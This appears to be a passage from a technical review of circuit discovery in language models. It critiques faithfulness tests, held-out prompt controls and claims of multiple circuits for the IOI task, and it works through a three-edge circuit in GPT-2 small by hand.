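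Training a mask with the whole complement removed can produce a set of removals whose errors happen to cancel out. One suggested remedy is to remove only part of the complement at a time, either a different random part each time or the most damaging part an adversary can find, so that the cancellation breaks down. The adversary has to choose one set of removals for a whole batch of prompts, because otherwise it could break even a good circuit by exploiting noise in single prompts. Partial removal is a sensible addition to testing the circuit alone, but not a replacement for it, because a circuit could pass with half of the complement running and fail with none of it running.

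### Prompts the search never used

The fourth comparison uses new prompts. Testing a circuit on held-out prompts of the same kind detects memorisation, as it did for DiscoGP's circuits on PARAREL, but it can't detect a shortcut that works on every prompt of that kind.

In the weight-sparse replication's version of IOI, a sentence such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" should continue with "him", to match the first name. All the training prompts paired a male name with a female one, so a circuit could do equally well by looking up the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second.

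The two strategies differ only when both people have the same gender, so a held-out test with only mixed-gender pairs would not have revealed the difference. The full model got 81% of the same-gender prompts right, so it can't have been relying on the second name alone. Of 100 pruning runs with different random seeds, 77 reached a low loss on the training task, but many of the resulting circuits gave the correct word a probability close to zero on same-gender prompts.

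Comparing the circuit with the full model matters here because, if the model also fails on the new prompts, the circuit's failure is not a flaw in the explanation and may even count in its favour.

Researchers can design such prompts by listing every cue that could give the right answer and breaking each one separately. For IOI, this means swapping the order of the names and using sentence templates that were not used to find the circuit. Even changes that ought to be irrelevant can affect which circuit the search finds. When Chen and colleagues changed only the names in the IOI prompts, EAP returned different circuits.

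Word frequency can also affect how well a circuit works on new inputs. Makou and colleagues tested each of their copying circuits on other sets of words. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found with rarer words scored 92.1% on more common ones, while circuits found with more common words scored 71.7% on rarer ones. The rare-word circuits were also larger, which probably explains much of the gap.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) made the broadest comparison of this kind in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the complexity, syntax or subject matter but not the relation between question and answer. In GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, they used EAP-IG to find a circuit for each variant the model could do, then ran each circuit on related variants. In one task, entity binding, the prompt lists several objects and the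 box each is in, and the model has to name the object in a particular box.

| Task | Pairs of variants | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Both circuits worked on each other's variant in fewer than a third of the pairs. This total mostly reflects entity binding, which made up three-quarters of the pairs, but the share was even lower for IOI. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found with questions about the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth object.

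These figures overstate how often a circuit fails outright. Rai and colleagues measured normalised logit difference with borrowed signals rather than accuracy with zeros. They counted a transfer as failed if the circuit did worse than the variant's own circuit by more than the estimated noise, so a circuit could fail by this measure and still answer most prompts correctly. The drop from 0.93 to 0.27 is serious, but a small drop that exceeds the noise might not be.

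One response is to include every variant in the search. The resulting circuit passes on more prompts, but a good score across varied prompts doesn't establish that one mechanism handles them all, because the circuit may merge several. Rai and colleagues searched on an equal mixture of addition and entity binding and got one circuit with a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. Circuits found on either task alone did badly on the other, at −0.17 and 0.12.

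Finally, an experimenter can look for the prompts on which the circuit does worst. Averages hide these prompts, which often share a feature that suggests what the circuit lacks. According to Makou and colleagues, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso showed in 2024 that the IOI circuit can fail systematically on ordinary inputs. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) cites the same work as evidence that circuit discovery generalises poorly to adversarial examples. The failures on ordinary inputs are more worrying, because an account of how a model does a task has to cover the usual examples of it.

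### A checklist for running the controls

1. Fix the circuit, the ablation and the main score before looking at any control.
2. Run the complement on the task and on at least one unrelated task. Average its accuracy over the possible answers.
3. Draw at least 100 random circuits of the same size from connected paths, and include any edge that almost every task needs.
4. Remove equally large sets of other highly ranked edges and compare the damage.
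5. If the search trained a mask, repeat it on an untrained copy of the model and on a nonsense version of the task.
6. Test new names, new templates and prompts that break each possible shortcut, always alongside the full model.
7. Read the 20 or so prompts on which the circuit and the model differ most.

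## What a passing circuit shows about how the model does the task

If a circuit passes the test, its parts can do the task, but most readers of a circuit paper want to know whether the full model does the task that way. This requires the parts to compute the same thing inside the full model as they do alone, and the model to depend on them for its answers. A circuit can score 100% alone even if neither condition holds.

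Chen and colleagues give the clearest evidence of this gap. They challenge what they call the functional anisotropy hypothesis, the usually unstated assumption that each ability of a language model has a single or nearly single mechanism somewhere in the network. To test it, they looked for circuits that perform the same task but share very few edges.

### Two circuits for one task

Their method first runs DiscoGP, restricted to edges, to find a circuit R. It then runs DiscoGP again with a fourth loss:

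L_overlap = (1/|E|) × Σ σ(l_e), summed over the edges e in R

Here |E| is the number of edges in the model, and σ(l_e) is the probability that the new mask keeps edge e. With weights λ_s for sparsity and λ_o for overlap, keeping an edge from R adds a penalty of (λ_s + λ_o)/|E|, while keeping any other edge adds λ_s/|E|. The larger penalty discourages reusing edges from R, but the search can still keep them if necessary.

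On IOI this produced the following pair, with everything outside each circuit set to zero.

| Circuit | Edges | Accuracy alone | Accuracy of the complement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,158 | 100% | 46.2% |
| B | 1,289 | 100% | 45.8% |

The circuits share 96 of the 2,351 edges that appear in at least one of them, or 4.1%. On the agreement tasks and a Python task, such pairs overlapped by 5.1% to 11.0%, and every circuit scored at least 91.3%. The penalty accounts for only some of the differences, since two ordinary DiscoGP runs with different random seeds overlapped by only 18.5% on IOI.

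Chen and colleagues describe an edge overlap of 4.1% as close to chance, but two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 edges, and A and B share roughly twice that. The node overlap is much higher, at 64.2%, partly because each circuit uses around 70% of all the nodes. Random sets of nodes that large would overlap by about 54%. A and B therefore consist mostly of the same heads and MLPs, with different connections between them.

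The complement scores are also evidence against A and B being independent mechanisms. Removing A leaves 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges in place, yet accuracy falls to 46.2%. If B gave the model a second, independent way to get the answer, its remaining edges should have kept accuracy higher. Either B needs some of the 96 edges it shares with A, or it works only when the rest of the model is switched off.

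Chen and colleagues' results don't establish their claim that such circuits are all active during normal operation, unlike backup heads, which take over only after damage. B got its perfect score running alone, so the score doesn't show what B contributes when the whole model is running. DiscoGP's completeness loss also penalises any circuit if the rest of the model can still answer without it, which makes the search less likely to find truly independent alternatives.

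### What twenty circuits have in common

In a larger experiment, Chen and colleagues ran the search 20 times with the overlap penalty. The circuits averaged 929 edges and 99.6% accuracy on IOI. Of the 7,382 edges that appeared in at least one circuit, only 11 appeared in all 20. Without the penalty, 20 of 6,560 edges appeared in every circuit. The result was similar for Pythia-160M, where 39 of 11,470 edges appeared in every circuit, though those circuits were only about 80% accurate.

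They take the shared fraction of 0.15% as evidence that the circuits don't converge on a common core. But this fraction can only fall with more runs, because each new circuit can remove edges from the common set and add edges to the combined one. Random circuits are a better comparison. Twenty random circuits of this size would almost certainly share no edges and would together cover about 14,300, nearly twice as many as the real circuits cover.

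The 11 common edges score over 90% on IOI when run alone. Chen and colleagues then tried every smaller combination of these edges and found that three of them are enough to score 86.7%.

### What three edges can compute

The three edges form a chain:

input → first MLP → value input of head 7 in layer 10 → output

(The numbering starts at zero, so layer 10 is the second-to-last of the twelve.) A circuit this small can be worked through by hand:

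1. The first MLP normally receives the embedding of each token plus the output of the attention heads in its layer. Here it gets only the embedding, so its output for a token depends on that token and its position, and on no other token in the prompt.
2. Head 7 receives these outputs as values. Its query and key inputs are zero, which leaves only constants, the same for every token. All the attention scores are therefore equal, and the head gives each of the n tokens a weight of 1/n.
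3. The head sends the resulting average to the output. No other component adds anything.

Apart from rescaling and a constant for each name, the circuit's preference between the two names is therefore

score("Mary") − score("John") = (1/n) × Σ d(w)

where the sum runs over the tokens w in the prompt, and d(w) is the amount by which a token favours "Mary" over "John". The circuit can't tell who gave the drink. It can't even tell which words stand next to each other, and it knows about word order only through the position information in the embeddings.

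In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the useful difference between the names is that "John" occurs twice. The names are random and the prompts include both name orders, so a preference for certain names, or for the name that comes first, would not get the circuit to 86.7%. Most likely, each mention of a name lowers that name's score. If each mention lowers it by 1, "Mary" scores −1 and "John" scores −2, so the circuit correctly picks "Mary".

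This would also explain the errors. If the one mention of "Mary" lowers her score by 5 and the two mentions of "John" lower his by only 2 each, the totals are −5 and −4, and the circuit picks "John".

This account is an inference from the wiring, since Chen and colleagues do not test what the circuit computes. It would fit well with an earlier finding by Wang and colleagues that some heads in GPT-2 small lower the score of the right name. If head 7 in layer 10 is one of them, it lowers that score in the full model, where it can attend mostly to the right name. In the three-edge circuit its attention is uniform, so it lowers the repeated name's score twice and the right name's score once. The head would then produce the right answer when the circuit runs alone, even though it hurts performance in the full model.

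Two easy experiments could test the inference. The first shuffles the words of each prompt. A circuit that only counts names should score about as well as before, apart from any effect of position. The second uses prompts that mention both names equally often, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary was tired, so John gave a drink to". The counting circuit should score close to chance on these prompts, while a model that follows the sentence should still give "Mary" a higher probability than "John".

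### Can a circuit do without the core?

When Chen and colleagues removed the three edges from the circuits they had found with the overlap penalty, average accuracy on IOI fell to 52.3%. When they barred DiscoGP from using these edges, it found no circuit that scored above 80%. A and B both score 100%, so they probably contain at least part of the chain. They may correct the errors of one counting trick in different ways, which would be much less surprising than two separate mechanisms for IOI.

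Chen and colleagues still conclude that the three edges are not essential. Their main argument is that DiscoGP can avoid all three if the prompts are divided by name order. For each order, it found circuits that they describe as highly functional and that use less than 3.5% of the model's edges.

But dividing the prompts by name order makes the task easier. When the order is fixed, a circuit can copy the name in one position, a shortcut that fails when the orders are mixed. The new circuits may therefore be doing a different task that has the same right answers. Testing each circuit on the opposite name order would show whether it uses this shortcut, because a circuit that copies by position would get nearly every answer wrong.

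### Cutting the three edges from the full model

The other argument comes from removing the edges from the otherwise intact model. The results are strange.

| Edges removed from the full model | Accuracy on IOI |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Input to MLP | 99.9% |
| MLP to head | 99.9% |
| Head to output | 99.8% |
| Input to MLP, MLP to head | 31.3% |
| Input to MLP, head to output | 31.4% |
| MLP to head, head to output | 31.6% |
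| All three | 31.2% |

So removing any one of the edges from the full model makes almost no difference, but removing one from the three-edge circuit leaves no path from the input to the output. Chen and colleagues write that removing a single edge "within the three-edge sheaf" makes almost no difference, which blurs this distinction because their figures are for the full model.

The paper doesn't explain why accuracy falls to about 31% when any two edges are removed. It describes the complement of the three-edge circuit as close to chance, but chance is 50% here. At 31%, the damaged model ranks the repeated name higher on more than two-thirds of the prompts, so it still has information about the names but uses it to favor the wrong one.

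The chain can't explain the collapse, because cutting one link already stops everything that flows along it. A second cut can do further damage only through other routes. In the last pair in the table, once the head's edge to the output is cut, the head can affect the answer only through the MLP in its own layer and the components of the final layer. The MLP-to-head edge carries just one of the 131 signals in the head's value input, so it is hard to see why cutting it as well should cause a further drop of 68 percentage points.

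A safety margin could explain the effects of the first two cuts in the table, but not why a third leaves accuracy unchanged. Suppose the right name leads by 3.5 and each cut reduces the lead by 2. The lead is 1.5 after one cut, which is still enough for the right answer, and −0.5 after two. A third cut would lower it to −2.5, which should push accuracy much closer to zero.

An unusual interaction between the edges or a fault in the code could have caused the collapse. Until someone repeats the experiment and reports logit differences as well as accuracy, the collapse is poor evidence about how GPT-2 performs IOI.

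### The subset-sum argument

Chen and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect many circuits for each task. Suppose each edge adds a fixed amount to the output on each prompt. A circuit's output is then the sum of its edges' contributions, and two circuits behave alike if their sums match. In this invented example, the numbers are contributions to the right name's lead over the wrong one:

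| Edge | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 3 |
| c | 2 | 2 |
| d | 2 | 2 |

A circuit of a and b gives a lead of 4 on both prompts. So does a circuit of c and d, although the two circuits have no edges in common.

With enough edges, some sums have to match closely. If a circuit has s edges and each contributes between −B and B, every sum lies between −sB and sB. The proof divides this range into bins of width δ. For D output numbers (the number of prompts times the number of scores on each), the number of bins is at most

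K = (⌈2sB/δ⌉ + 1)^D

If there are more circuits of size s than bins, at least two circuits must fall into the same bin, so their corresponding outputs differ by at most δ. A stricter counting argument guarantees that two such circuits have little overlap. If the full model's highest-scoring answer leads every alternative by more than twice the error that pruning introduces, pruning can't change the answer.

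The last step doesn't follow from the previous one without a further assumption. The counting shows that two circuits match each other, but not that either matches the full model, since two circuits that always chose the repeated name could also share a bin. Chen and colleagues assume that any pruned circuit's output stays close to the full model's. Taken literally, this assumption would make every circuit perfect, including one with no edges.

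The assumption that contributions add up is also doubtful. It might hold for small changes to the network, but extracting these circuits removes about 97% of the edges. Attention multiplies signals together, so the effect of one edge depends on which others are present. The proof also leaves out layer normalisation, which rescales the remaining signals when others are removed.

Even if all the assumptions held, the guarantee would cover few prompts. The proof uses one edge for each head and MLP, or 156 for GPT-2 small, so there are fewer than 10^46 circuits of any one size. With one score per prompt and 100 bins per score, 23 prompts give 10^46 bins. Matching circuits may well exist for 23 or more prompts, but the counting no longer guarantees them. Using all 32,491 edges would allow far more circuits, but the proof would have to account for how each cut changes what later components compute.

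The fewer numbers a circuit has to match, the more circuits will match them, and a choice between two names gives a circuit very little to match. Chen and colleagues found evidence of this with Edge Pruning. When they trained its masks only to give the right answer on IOI, the two least similar circuits overlapped by 6.4%. When they trained the masks to match the model's probabilities over the whole vocabulary, the lowest overlap was 34.0%. On the Python task, the figures were 10.9% and 34.4%.

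They interpret the higher overlap as an artefact that makes the method look more consistent than it is. The overlap could equally be higher because a more demanding objective rules out circuits that get the right answer in a different way from the model.

### Different edges, one mechanism

Two circuits with different edges may also be doing the same thing. Makou and colleagues argue for this view on the basis of their 75 copying circuits, which they found with ACDC for sets of words that ranged from rare to common. (Jingcheng Niu worked on both this study and Chen and colleagues' paper.)

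In Pythia-1.4B, most of the variation between circuits comes from rerunning the search rather than from changing the kind of words. Two runs with the same kind of words had an average overlap of 38.5%, compared with 36.6% for runs with different kinds. The fact that only 15.4% of the edges appear under all five word conditions is therefore weak evidence that the circuits are specialised for particular kinds of words.

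Makou and colleagues then tested whether the edges found for only one kind of word are useful only for those words. They started with the core of edges common to all five conditions, added the edges specific to one condition, and measured how much accuracy rose:

transfer efficiency = (average rise on the other kinds of words) / (rise on the edges' own kind of words)

If accuracy rose from 20% to 90% on the words used to find the edges and from 20% to 88% on other words, the transfer efficiency would be 68/70, or 97%. The measured values ranged from 81.4% in the smallest model to 97.0% in the largest. The same number of random edges raised accuracy by only 1–3%, so the specific edges did help, but with almost any words. Only 1–2% of them were stable enough to appear in every repeated run for their condition.

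A larger core, made up of the edges shared by most conditions, recovered at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy in every model except the smallest. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement gave similar results.

Two different mechanisms could both copy rare and common words, so high transfer doesn't prove that the model uses a single mechanism. Makou and colleagues therefore also swapped internal activations between prompts with different kinds of words, and report that the activations were interchangeable. Swapping activations gives better evidence than transfer because it tests the intermediate steps as well as the answers.

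To check that their circuit tests could detect a real difference, they also trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. In six of these models, direct ablations confirmed that the two rules used different groups of components, and the circuit tests then found differences in both structure and function. Without this check, finding no difference between rare and common words might only have meant that the tests were insensitive.

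These findings make low edge overlap a weak argument for separate mechanisms, but they don't establish what A and B do. The copying circuits depend on borrowed signals, and in the larger models they fall to near chance with zeros. A and B do work with zeros, so an experimenter could run a similar swap on them directly. This would involve choosing a head in both circuits, running A on a prompt about one pair of people and B on a prompt about another, and pasting the head's output from A into B. If B's answer changed as expected from A's prompt, the head would play the same role in both circuits. If this held for most of the shared heads, it would be reasonable to call A and B one mechanism.

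### Merging circuits

Some evidence suggests that a model's abilities lie in separable parts. Yu and colleagues tested whether two circuits can share a network without disturbing each other by merging pairs of circuits for six agreement tasks. They found accuracies of 80% to 100%, which suggests that a circuit can perform its task without everything outside it being switched off.

Average accuracy over all 30 results fell from 96.8% for the original circuits to 93.3% after merging. Accuracy fell in 26 cases and rose in four, all on noun agreement after merging with a pronoun circuit. For example, the circuit for ordinary nouns rose from 94.7% to 99.7% when merged with either pronoun circuit. Extra edges can therefore help a circuit even when they come from a circuit for another task.

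Yu and colleagues are right to conclude only that some modularity can be recovered from a trained model. The six tasks are closely related, so one of the two circuits in a merger might already be able to do both tasks. Running each original circuit on the other's task would show whether merging them added anything. Merging a circuit for IOI with one for factual recall would be a harder test because these tasks have less in common.

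The overlap between circuits is another reason for caution. Yu and colleagues report that circuits for similar tasks share more edges than circuits for dissimilar ones, but they don't compare different circuits for the same task. Chen and colleagues provide that comparison through runs with different random seeds, although they prune only edges, while Yu and colleagues also prune weights.

| Circuits compared | Edge overlap |
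|---|---|
| Noun and noun, different seeds | 22.8% |
| Irregular noun and irregular noun, different seeds | 19.7% |
| Noun and irregular noun | 21.1% |
| Pronoun gender and pronoun gender, different seeds | 21.0% |
| Pronoun gender and pronoun number | 18.3% |
| Pronoun gender and noun | 14.9% |

The circuits for ordinary and irregular nouns overlap about as much as two circuits for the same task do, so nobody could tell from the overlap alone whether two circuits came from one task or from two related ones. An overlap of 20% is therefore weak evidence that two tasks use the same mechanism, and an overlap of 4% is weak evidence that one task uses two different mechanisms.

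### Several explanations of the same network

If these ambiguities came from imperfect search methods, an exhaustive search should find a single correct explanation. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using MLPs small enough to check every candidate. They trained the MLPs on Boolean functions, which take true-or-false inputs and give a true-or-false answer.

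According to Makou and colleagues' summary, the study tried two strategies. One finds a circuit and then works out what algorithm it follows. The other starts with an algorithm and looks for a part of the network that matches it. Neither gave a unique answer. A network could contain several circuits that made no errors, a single circuit could have several valid interpretations, and several algorithms could match the same network. The number of valid explanations grew sharply with the size of the network.

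A simple function shows how two algorithms can be impossible to tell apart by their answers. "Either P or Q, but not both" can be computed in at least two ways:

- (P or Q) and not (P and Q)
- (P and not Q) or (Q and not P)

Both algorithms give the right answer for all four combinations of inputs, so measuring accuracy can't show which one a network uses. But their intermediate steps differ. When P and Q are both true, one algorithm computes "P or Q", which is true, while the other computes "P and not Q" and "Q and not P", which are both false. An experimenter can look for these values inside the network and change them to see whether the answer changes as it would under that algorithm. The study's more troubling result is that several algorithms can still fit the network's behavior after such tests.

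Chen and colleagues regard this as foundational evidence, but they point out that results from such simple networks provide little direct evidence about circuits in transformers. Training on a huge variety of text might constrain language models more and leave fewer valid explanations for each task, or their much larger size might allow many more. Makou and colleagues see their copying circuits as evidence that the problem persists in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. However, they show this only for the choice of edges, and they argue that the computation stays the same.

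Choosing a circuit and interpreting it are therefore separate problems. The three-edge circuit is unusual because its wiring allows few interpretations. Even if we knew that circuit A was the right choice for IOI, we would still have to work out what its 1,158 edges compute.
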